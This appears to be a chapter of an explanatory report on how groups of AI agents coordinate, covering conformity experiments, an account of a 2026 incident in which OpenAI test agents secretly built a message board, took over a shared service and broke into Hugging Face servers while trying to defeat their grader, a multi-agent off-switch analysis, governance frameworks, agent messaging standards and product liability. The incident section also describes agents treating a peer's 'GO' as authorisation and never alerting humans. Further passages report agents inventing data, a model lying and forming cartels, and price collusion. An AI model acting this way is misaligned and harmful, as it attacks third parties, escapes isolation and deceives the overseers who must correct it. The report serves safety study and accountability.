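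The strength of conformity, β, usually fell as the group grew. According to the preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), a group of N agents reaches full agreement quickly only if

β > ½ ln N

For 1,000 agents, the threshold is about 3.5. Below it, the time to reach agreement grows exponentially with group size, so large groups stay divided in practice. The limit on group size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The evidence for the largest groups is thinner because the preprint includes only one complete run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents.

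The two experiments probably gave different results because their agents could see different amounts of information. In the naming game, an agent has a record of its last five interactions, however large the group is, while in the majority experiment, the list of other agents' choices grows with the group. Changing what agents can see may therefore also change the group size at which they stop agreeing.

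All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Choosing between two arbitrary labels is also far simpler than dividing work, and De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show only that "a basic ingredient is in place" for teamwork.

To measure how many agents it takes to change a convention, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a different letter from the one the group had settled on. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

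In the conformity experiments described earlier, De Marzo and colleagues found that such a change can outlast its cause. They added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them, and the group kept its new opinion. An investigator who examined only the remaining agents would not find the cause.

### Predicting how often, but not which time

Exchanging arguments is closer to real teamwork than choosing a letter. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, analysed 9,600 groups, usually of 32 agents, that discussed mathematics problems or political statements over eight rounds. The agents received messages from some of the others, with a label that marked each sender as friendly or unfriendly. The simplest form of the model is

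P = σ(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ)

P is the probability that agent i supports the first answer, σ is a standard S-shaped curve, and sⱼ is agent j's current answer, +1 or −1. Jᵢⱼ is 1 for a friendly connection, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for none. Agent i's own leaning is gᵢ, and β again measures the strength of social influence. The predictions improved greatly when El and colleagues let friendly and unfriendly connections differ in strength.

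The improved version predicted an agent's next answer with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a measure where assuming that no agent changes its answer scores 50%. Given only the initial answers, its accuracy over all eight rounds was 61% to 77%, compared with 53% to 65% when assuming no changes. It also worked for a group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The model was best at predicting the mix of outcomes, such as the shares of groups that kept or reversed their first majority. On average, its predicted shares were within about three to five percentage points of the observed ones. The outcome for a single group was much harder to predict. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same members, question and connections, and the runs often ended differently.

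An operator could use such a model to estimate how often a type of group will fail, but not to guarantee that a particular group won't. Even that estimate requires a short list of possible choices. Agents fighting over a server can invent new actions, so no similar equation exists for Anthropic's conflict experiment. The experiment instead measured frequencies over 120 episodes per language model, and these may change if the task, tools or language model changes.

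Simple rules can also describe agents outside the laboratory. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied OpenAI agents that had begun using a public wiki without anyone instructing them to. They found that the agents copied page choices, names and wording roughly in proportion to how often each was visible to them.

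## The OpenAI agents that coordinated an attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing separately from one another found a way to communicate and together broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to do this, and the test's design did not call for coordination.

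Two accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's own, which it summarises in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning agents wrote before acting.

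### Isolation as the design

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can attack software. In each exercise, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in an isolated virtual computer called a sandbox. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

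OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, using a tool that lets them delegate tasks and exchange messages. It had not enabled that tool for these agents, which were meant to work alone. OpenAI had also separated their computers, but the agents all obtained software packages from one shared service, and they discovered that they could leave messages there.

### From a request for help to a division of labour

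The trouble began with exercises that the agents couldn't solve. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises are impossible to solve through the intended weakness. This estimate may be higher than 22% because models had solved some exercises in other ways.

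On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its exercise concluded that the exercise was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Other agents found the request and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Some agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it.

The agents soon shared a way to work out the hidden text for any exercise. They could have submitted this text for full marks, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they had obtained it. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automatic grader would check this. They spread this mistaken belief on the board along with useful discoveries, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round the supposed check.

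About ten hours after the first request, a second agent assigned the same exercise arrived. It had a much larger computing budget, so PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The second agent became an important coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from about 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with this coordinator.

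The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same project. Agents hoped to find records there that would show how the grader worked. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and others reproduced it. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours soon joined in. New coordinators emerged and assigned agents to separate parts of the attack, while the earlier coordinator played a smaller role.

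The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and some commentators have also called them a swarm. They coordinated through shared traces, as a swarm does, but unlike the e-pucks that followed a beacon, they also had managers and assigned jobs.

### A protocol that nobody wrote in advance

As the board grew, the agents developed rules for using it. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, STOP to end an activity, and VETO to block a proposal. An "owner" was in charge of a shared resource. Nobody had set these rules in advance, but the rules worked much like a coordination protocol once enough agents followed them.

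Some agents applied the rules carefully. One team allowed only one agent to update a shared file. When the file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, another agent looked up how long a teammate had waited in an earlier case. It then announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later returned, thanked it for taking over and said it would hold off on making changes.

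Personal mailboxes show how a rule could spread. The first agent to create one received no messages in it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea because the main list had become too long. Other agents began to use its mailbox, and a later agent copied a similar one it had seen. By the end of 13 July, the investigators had counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes.

The agents also tried to establish who had authority to give orders. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing important messages cryptographically. They signed 429 messages, but one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

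The rules often failed because nothing enforced them. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, took the silence as consent and went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and planned to restore it and post a VETO. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs were blocking a shared queue and that their owners had ignored requests to pause. These conflicts resemble the ones in Anthropic's server experiment, except that here most of the agents had the same goal.

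It is also unclear how much the hierarchy mattered. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, for reasons the investigators could not determine. All eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by then, and activity fell sharply. The fall doesn't show whether the group depended on its coordinators, because so many other agents stopped at the same time. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

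### How the attack became a shared goal

Most of the agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated the message as authorisation, although the sender had no more authority than it did.

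Some agents volunteered to help the group by running experiments that could end their own runs, and others pressed them to keep their promises. This is good evidence that agents adopted goals from one another, because the volunteers stood to gain little or nothing from the experiments.

The evidence on the attack itself is more mixed. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 referred to an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 to helping others. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. Most of these agents apparently already wanted to get past the grader, so the board largely gave them a new way to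 do it.

A few agents refused to participate, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The group also kept some ethical limits. When one agent asked the others for permission to e-mail a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the requesting agent complied. The objector's name, as it appears in the requesting agent's reasoning, matches that of the agent that had first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

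The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. A clear way to report problems might have helped, although those agents did not look for one.

### Did training in teamwork cause it?

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication generalised from multi-agent training. In other words, models that had learned to work together through an approved tool began to look for partners when they didn't have that tool.

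After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records and found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised communication channels. Usually one agent had left a note in a shared system, often as a memory aid, and others had realised they could reply. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

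This shows that the behaviour became more serious during training, but not that training in teamwork caused it. OpenAI's technical report adds that the research model was trained while agents were already using an unintended message board. Agents may therefore have learned from using the board that it helps with difficult tasks, rather than generalising from the approved tool. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained in the same way but without the teamwork.

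Such a comparison would be the best test. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, only one of them with the collaboration tool, and give both unsolvable tasks and access to a shared service. If both started message boards equally often, OpenAI's explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete. Wijk and colleagues can't settle the question because their investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

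### What tests of single agents could have shown

Testers could have learned a lot by testing one agent at a time. They could have given an agent an impossible exercise, a large budget and access to a shared service, then watched whether it stopped, cheated or left a note. They could also have planted messages from invented peers to see whether the agent joined their project or treated GO as permission. Flint and colleagues used a similar approach when they predicted how groups would behave from a single agent's responses to different histories.

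The results of such a test would have depended greatly on its conditions. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part in the message board, so a short test would have underestimated the problem. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products, so a reassuring result from the product would not have applied to the research version.

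A small test can also miss rare behaviour that is likely to appear in a large run, especially if one request is enough to attract hundreds of agents. Suppose that each agent independently has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. A test of 100 agents has only a 1% chance of revealing the behaviour, but a run of 20,000 agents has an 86% chance of producing at least one board. These numbers are invented, and real copies of a model do not act independently.

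Testing a single agent could not have shown which agent would become a coordinator, which rules would spread or what the group could achieve by combining its discoveries. Finding out would have required running many agents together under much stronger containment, since the July attack took place during a test.

### Does safety compose?

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the incident to argue that the safety of individual agents often does not carry over to the group. Anderson writes that working as a group made the agents' misbehaviour worse, because they copied their peers, and made them more capable, because they could use one another's discoveries.

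The second claim is better supported. Some experiments on the grader needed one agent to end its run and others to receive the result, so no agent could have done them alone. Anderson acknowledges an objection to the first claim, which is that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found it might therefore have been easier to influence, and the same selection may explain why none reported the others.

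In this incident, a group of agents turned individual cheating into a much larger attack, but it is not a clear example of safe agents forming an unsafe group. Altmann and colleagues' test requires each agent to meet the specification alone, and many of these agents were already breaking the rules of their exercise. OpenAI had also turned off some of the usual safeguards.

Anderson also expects such groups to develop more ambitious goals, since an agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit others. Anderson admits that the evidence partly contradicts this, because the group stayed focused on passing its exercises. Anderson suggests that clearing message boards could favour the most persistent groups. But the agents that built the July board came from newly launched runs, so their persistence more likely came from the model's training than from the survival of any group. Anderson also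 cites experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which it was easy, at least for now, to prevent misaligned ideas from spreading between agents.

A mathematical result strengthens the composition argument. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In the standard off-switch game, an agent that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person decide whether to switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that individually corrigible agents can become incorrigible as a group once they take one another's choices into account.

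An invented example shows one way this can happen. An action has a 70% chance of gaining 10 points for an agent's user and a 30% chance of losing 10. Acting without asking gains 4 points on average. Asking a person who can tell which outcome will follow gains 7 on average, because that person will block the action if it would lose points, so a single agent asks.

Now suppose two agents serve different users and only one can take the opportunity. If both ask and the action is safe, the person picks one at random. If only one asks, the other takes the opportunity first. If neither asks, each is equally likely to take it first. The table gives the first agent's expected points.

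| | Second agent asks | Second agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| First agent asks | 3.5 | 0 |
| First agent acts | 4 | 2 |

Each agent expects more points if it acts without asking, whatever the other does. Both therefore act and expect 2 points each, although they would have expected 3.5 each if both had asked. Competition discourages them from asking, though each is still as willing as before to accept correction when it works alone.

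Groups don't always escape correction. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) gives conditions under which an agent facing an opponent still does best to ask a human. The agent typically has more reason to ask when it is less sure which game it is playing, and less reason when the human is likely to give harmful instructions. A designer could also remove the race in the example by making approval a technical requirement for both agents.

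The Hugging Face incident is at most a loose parallel, because the agents were mainly cooperating rather than racing one another. OpenAI could also stop their runs once it decided to. The result matters more for future systems in which agents gain an advantage by acting before anyone can check them.

### Signs that OpenAI saw before July

Agents had left notes for one another before the July board. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file on proteins that it could not reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. These agents were not taking a cybersecurity test, which suggests that agents blocked in other kinds of work could also improvise ways to cooperate.

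OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert link it to an ExploitGym run that uses a shared service as a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI takes it offline |
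| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity and then to their role in the Hugging Face attack |

When OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, it also erased the old messages. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the company says that the leaders handling the July problem, who were deciding whether to restart, did not know about the board or did not understand its significance.

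OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. No such system was running on these tests in July. The claim is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system would detect an unfamiliar kind of failure.

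### Separating the causes

PHASEONE10841 started the main board and prompted the search for access to Hugging Face. Without PHASEONE10841, events would have gone differently, but agents would probably still have coordinated, because others had already started a board that day. The coordinator seems to have been even less decisive for the attack, since it issued only a minority of the assignments and did not lead the break-in.

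The agents that joined made the attack larger, and some made discoveries that others depended on. But hundreds of agents used the same model and faced similar problems, so another might have made the same discoveries later. The counterfactual test therefore works poorly for agents that can replace one another. To apply it properly, investigators would have to rerun thousands of agents many times, with and without particular members.

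The unsolvable exercises are a better candidate, since agents with these exercises dominated the board. Removing them would probably have made the July attack much less likely, but it would not have removed the underlying tendency, which had already appeared in May on other tasks. Training probably explains much of that tendency, but the evidence does not yet show which part of the training was responsible.

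OpenAI had the clearest chance to prevent the attack. The company ran agents with large budgets on exercises that might be impossible, connected them to a shared service and did not monitor their reasoning. It then restarted the tests without understanding how the agents had been communicating. If it had waited to restart them until it understood this, the July attack would not have happened when it did.

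Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators should start from such decisions. They count 64 days between the first warning in May and the shutdown of the last active copy of the research model on 29 July. Their timeline mistakenly places the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under the alert of 27 June. Those figures describe the board that began on 8 July, but the error doesn't affect the main argument. Explaining why the model misbehaved doesn't excuse OpenAI, because the company trained the model and chose the conditions in which it ran.

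OpenAI has announced that it is now rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anderson warns that teaching agents to resist one another can have side effects. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied and formed cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks.

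### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Their report did not cover safeguards, the full extent of the security damage or OpenAI's own investigation. They could not run the research model themselves, and some of the records were unreliable.

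On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. They thought the main coordinator's name referred to a phase of a project until the third visit, when they received a much fuller set. With the smaller set alone, they might never have identified the agent responsible for hundreds of assignments.

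Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, because many were millions of tokens long. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, which may have made the agents' behaviour look more innocent or better coordinated than it was. They did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed.

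Outsiders still can't check much of this analysis. *The Crowd in the Machine*, a September 2026 study of the incident, notes that the company that produced the full transcripts still keeps them sealed. The study acknowledges that its account of the agents as a social group is an interpretation, and researchers would need the transcripts to test it.

Later disclosures suggest that the problem extends beyond one model or company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem but now attributes it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. In its September update, OpenAI still called the incident the most severe of its kind it had found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their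 models hacked real systems during testing. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories for unauthorised coordination across separate tests.

Legal responsibility for the incident remains unsettled. Nguyen and colleagues report that by November 2026 a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were conducting inquiries into it.

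## Agents with different owners: message standards, testing and liability

OpenAI owned all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could switch them off once it understood what they were doing. When agents belong to different companies, each company can inspect and stop only its own. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* examines what assurance is possible in that situation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote this framework at the Gradient Institute, a research group, for Australia's industry department, which published it in August.

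### Three tiers of control

The framework sorts systems by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Failures that become prominent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | It knows its own agents | Misread handovers, errors that spread between agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, under an agreement or a platform's terms | The agreement and shared systems vouch for members | Bluffing, price collusion, exhausted resources, unstable markets |
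| Open environments | Nobody, though some agents follow voluntary standards | Verification, or none | Fake identities, attacks through shared tools, agents that copy themselves |

Each tier adds new failures to those of the previous one. A company can also change tier without noticing, for example when it builds a customer-service agent to talk to people and a customer sends an agent instead. The company is then dealing with an agent it has never tested against and can't inspect.

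Such encounters were still uncommon when Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, marketplaces and other businesses in mid-2026. Few of these businesses had deliberately connected several agents, even internally. In many of the framework's examples of dealings between companies, one side is still a person. For example, Pactum's software negotiates with Walmart's suppliers, who are human. Much of the framework is therefore a forecast, based on laboratory experiments and on markets where simpler programs already trade.

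### What changes between companies

Two agents can interpret the same correctly completed form differently, because a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" may mean one thing in the sender's company and another in the receiver's. Nothing prompts either agent to check, so the mistake stays hidden until someone acts on it.

Using models from different developers offers only limited protection against shared mistakes. In a public experiment called AI Village, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file whose name suggested it held the list. Four agents then spent four days searching for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them the list didn't exist. Reid and colleagues also cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of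 the time.

Agents with conflicting interests may also exaggerate how badly they need a shared resource, or say they have finished a job when they haven't. Sellers' agents may learn to keep prices high. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing software. The programs couldn't communicate directly with one another, and they weren't language models.

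Mistakes are also harder to reverse. In one of the framework's hypothetical cases, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller now has an agreement, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

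For each failure, Reid and colleagues list possible controls and who could apply them. A company can restrict its own agent's permissions or require a person to approve large purchases. An agreement between companies can define shared terms and set a period for cancelling a deal. Whoever runs the shared systems can delay transactions, look for prices that move together, or pause trading. Who applies the controls matters most for collusion, because the companies that profit from it have little reason to look for it.

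The framework doesn't prescribe any of these controls or estimate how much each reduces failures. Some also depend on institutions that don't exist yet, such as a widely trusted issuer of agent identities. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. A reputation score that counts every agent as an independent source would be easy to manipulate there.

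*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) concludes that none of the failures is entirely new. Agents make them happen faster and on a larger scale, and leave people less time to intervene.

### Testing the assembled system

Reid and colleagues want organisations to assemble the agents as they will run in practice and test them together over many rounds. Problems such as collusion develop as agents respond to one another, so testing with single questions and answers won't reveal them. Testers would make the tests more realistic in stages and plant faults where agents connect, then measure whether the group contains each fault, amplifies it or recovers.

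A company that owns all the agents can organise joint testing itself. When the agents have several owners, no company can assemble the full system because it has no access to the others' agents. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that agreements make joint testing a condition of membership and provide a shared place to do it.

If the other companies are unknown or refuse a joint test, a company can test with stand-ins for their agents, including copies of its own. Reid and colleagues consider this less valid than a joint test. Copies in particular probably interpret each term the same way, so the test would miss the differences in meaning that cause trouble between companies.

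### Why a good result may not last

The results of a joint test apply only to the agent versions that took part. Reid and colleagues warned in their 2025 report on single-owner systems that rewording an instruction or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. If ten companies each update their agents once a month, at different times, the tested combination is out of date after about three days.

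An agent's surroundings also change, partly because of the agents themselves. Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that passes its test in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later, dozens of agents compete for the same places and have adapted their strategies, so the old result is a poor guide to how the agent will perform.

Agents may also behave differently when real money is at stake than in a test, and a company could test a more cautious version of its agent than the one it uses in business. A test can prove that an agent is able to deceive a partner, but not that it is unable to. In small live trials, the extra human supervision may correct failures that will appear once the supervisors leave.

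The 2025 report suggests allowing for these differences with a safety factor:

estimated failure rate in use = p × n

Here p is the failure rate in simulation and n is a safety factor, which is larger when the simulation is less like real use. Reid and colleagues give no values for n, and there is little data for calculating them. If a simulation produces no failures, a cautious company would multiply n by the highest failure rate consistent with the runs, rather than by zero. For 300 independent runs, that rate is about 1% at 95% confidence, so with a safety factor of 5 the company would plan for a failure rate of about 5%.

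### What a message standard settles

Companies need a common way for their agents to exchange requests before they can agree on much else. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for this purpose, which Google launched in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations in April. That figure doesn't measure how many of them let their agents deal with other companies' agents.

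The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A defines four things. An agent card describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is a unit of work with an ID, a history and a current state. An artifact is the result, such as a document or a schedule.

A client sees only the other agent's card and the progress of the task, not the agent's model, tools, memory or plan. Companies have good commercial reasons to want this privacy, but it prevents the client from checking how the other agent has interpreted a request.

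### One task from request to result

In an invented example, a house has a car charger from one company and a heating system from another, each with its own agent. The cable that supplies both can safely carry 11 kilowatts. The charger will use 7 overnight, which leaves 4 for the heating, so the charger's agent delegates a task:

1. It finds the heating agent's card, which confirms that the heating agent can plan schedules, and logs in.
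2. It sends a message with a maximum power of 4 kilowatts between 22:00 and 06:00.
3. The heating agent creates a task, whose state changes from "submitted" to "working".
4. The heating agent needs to know the lowest acceptable room temperature, so the state changes to "input required". The charger's agent replies with 17 degrees, and work resumes.
5. The heating agent returns a schedule that uses 4 kilowatts in every hour, and the state becomes "completed".

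The charger's manufacturer uses "4 kilowatts" to mean the power at any moment, but the heating manufacturer uses it to mean an hourly average. The heating schedule therefore runs the heater at 8 kilowatts for only half of each hour. When the heater is on, the cable carries 15 kilowatts, overheats and sets the house on fire.

Every message was valid, but in Google Cloud's technical reference *REST Resource*, "completed" means only that a task is finished, not that the result is safe. If the charger's agent had spotted the mistake in time, it would have had to begin a new exchange in the same context, because a finished task can't restart, according to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*.

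A2A leaves the companies to decide what a power limit means, which device has priority, whether the division is fair and what happens if an agent does not keep to an agreement. The aircraft protocol fixes the manoeuvre as well as the message. Companies could add similar rules for household power through extensions, which A2A allows and an agent can list as supported, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. An extension could define the limit as power at any moment and forbid the charger to start until a meter confirms that there is enough capacity, but both manufacturers would have to adopt it.

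### The fishing simulation

Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, try to fill part of this gap with a coordination layer called REP. Each agent sends its decision together with a "sensitivity", a statement of how the decision would change under other conditions. A fishing company's agent might state that it would send out fewer boats if the others did the same. The software combines the sensitivities from neighbouring agents and uses them to adjust variables that influence each agent's next decision:

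θᵢ(t + 1) = θᵢ(t) − η gᵢ(t)

θᵢ(t) stands for agent i's variables in round t, gᵢ(t) for the combined signal from its neighbours, and η for the size of the adjustment. No central controller makes the decisions. The coordination is partly designed, because engineers choose the variables and how to combine the signals, while the pattern of fishing emerges from the agents' responses.

Chopra (2026), in *Intelligence is in the Interaction*, an article for the MIT Media Lab, describes a simulation in which six identical agents fished the same waters for 35 rounds, each trying to maximise its own catch. The simulation compared agents using an added layer, REP, with a version called "A2A", in which agents shared their decisions and reasoning without that layer. In both versions, the agents soon reduced the fish population from about 2,500 to below 200, but only the REP agents let it recover.

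| | Messages alone | With REP |
|---|---|---|
| Fish population after the crash | Stayed at 29 | Recovered to 701 |
| Total catch | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

With messages alone, most agents eventually fished less, but at different times. When the stock began to recover, a single agent could stop the recovery by fishing more. With REP, the agents tended to hold back at the same time.

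The result supports the claim that agents can exchange plenty of information without coordinating, but it's weak evidence for the size of the improvement. Chopra doesn't give the number of runs. The REP population rose and fell in cycles, so the figure of 701 might have been quite different a few rounds earlier or later. Chopra is also the lead author of the REP paper and so has an interest in its success. "A2A" refers to a style of exchanging messages, so the simulation doesn't compare REP with every arrangement that companies could build on the A2A standard.

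The 2025 paper reports a less favourable result. In that version, 12 agents running Claude 3 Haiku, a small and now old model, fished for eight seasons, and the researchers averaged five trials. REP only delayed the collapse, keeping the fish above a critical level for two seasons longer. This experiment doesn't match the paper's description of its methods, which mentions five to eight agents and 20 rounds.

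The paper also lists sustainable quotas as the variable that REP adjusts in the fishing game. The added layer may therefore have directed the agents' attention to conservation as well as improving their timing. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same quota and let only one group exchange sensitivities.

Honesty is a more serious problem when agents have different owners. Sensitivities aren't binding, so an agent could offer to hold back, wait for the others to do so and then take the fish. Chopra and colleagues assume that agents cooperate and leave false reports to future work. Between competitors, REP would probably need enforceable quotas or some other penalty for cheating.

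### Who pays for the house fire

In the house fire, each agent kept to its own manufacturer's specification. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, even if it runs in the cloud. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Member states must implement the new directive in national law by the same date, and the homeowner would rely on that law.

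The homeowner must prove that they suffered damage, that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so meeting the manufacturer's own specification isn't a complete defence. A court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to connect to the product. Both manufacturers built their agents to work with other companies' devices, so the homeowner could argue that each should have foreseen a disagreement about what "maximum power" meant.

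Proving this could require records that only the manufacturers have. If the homeowner presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The directive then eases the burden of proof in several situations:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.
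- It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the homeowner shows that what they have to prove is likely.

The manufacturer can challenge each presumption. The last one would probably help the homeowner most, because an expert could show that the two meanings of the limit probably caused the overload without reconstructing how each language model reached its decision. If both manufacturers are liable, the homeowner can claim the full amount from either, without waiting for engineers to work out which agent or step to blame. The manufacturers can then settle their shares between themselves.

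The manufacturers still need good records to defend themselves and divide the cost. Reid and colleagues point out that each company keeps its own logs, which may be impossible to combine afterwards. They recommend shared identities for agents and a protected log in which each company signs the record of its own agent's actions. Signing commits the company to that account, though it doesn't prove that the account is true.

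A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be weak here because engineers have long known the difference between peak and average power.

The directive entitles people, but not companies, to compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the company whose agent overspent on servers or the customers who paid inflated prices. They would have to rely on other law, such as contract or competition law.

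### Could the group itself be responsible?

Some harms may be hard to trace to a defect in any one company's product. In *Q&A*, Franklin and Rachman (2026) interviewed Christian List, a philosopher who helped develop the theory of group agency, which holds that some groups are agents in their own right. Such a group must have goals and some representation of its surroundings, and be able to act on those surroundings to pursue its goals. A well-organised company meets these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square doesn't, even though its movements form a pattern.

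The charger and heating system don't meet the conditions either. Their agents assumed different power limits and had separate goals, and nothing combined these into a joint view. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a more plausible case, because they recorded their discoveries on a common board and divided work towards a shared aim. Whether they were organised enough to count as a single agent is debatable, because some ignored the board's rules and many stopped partway through.

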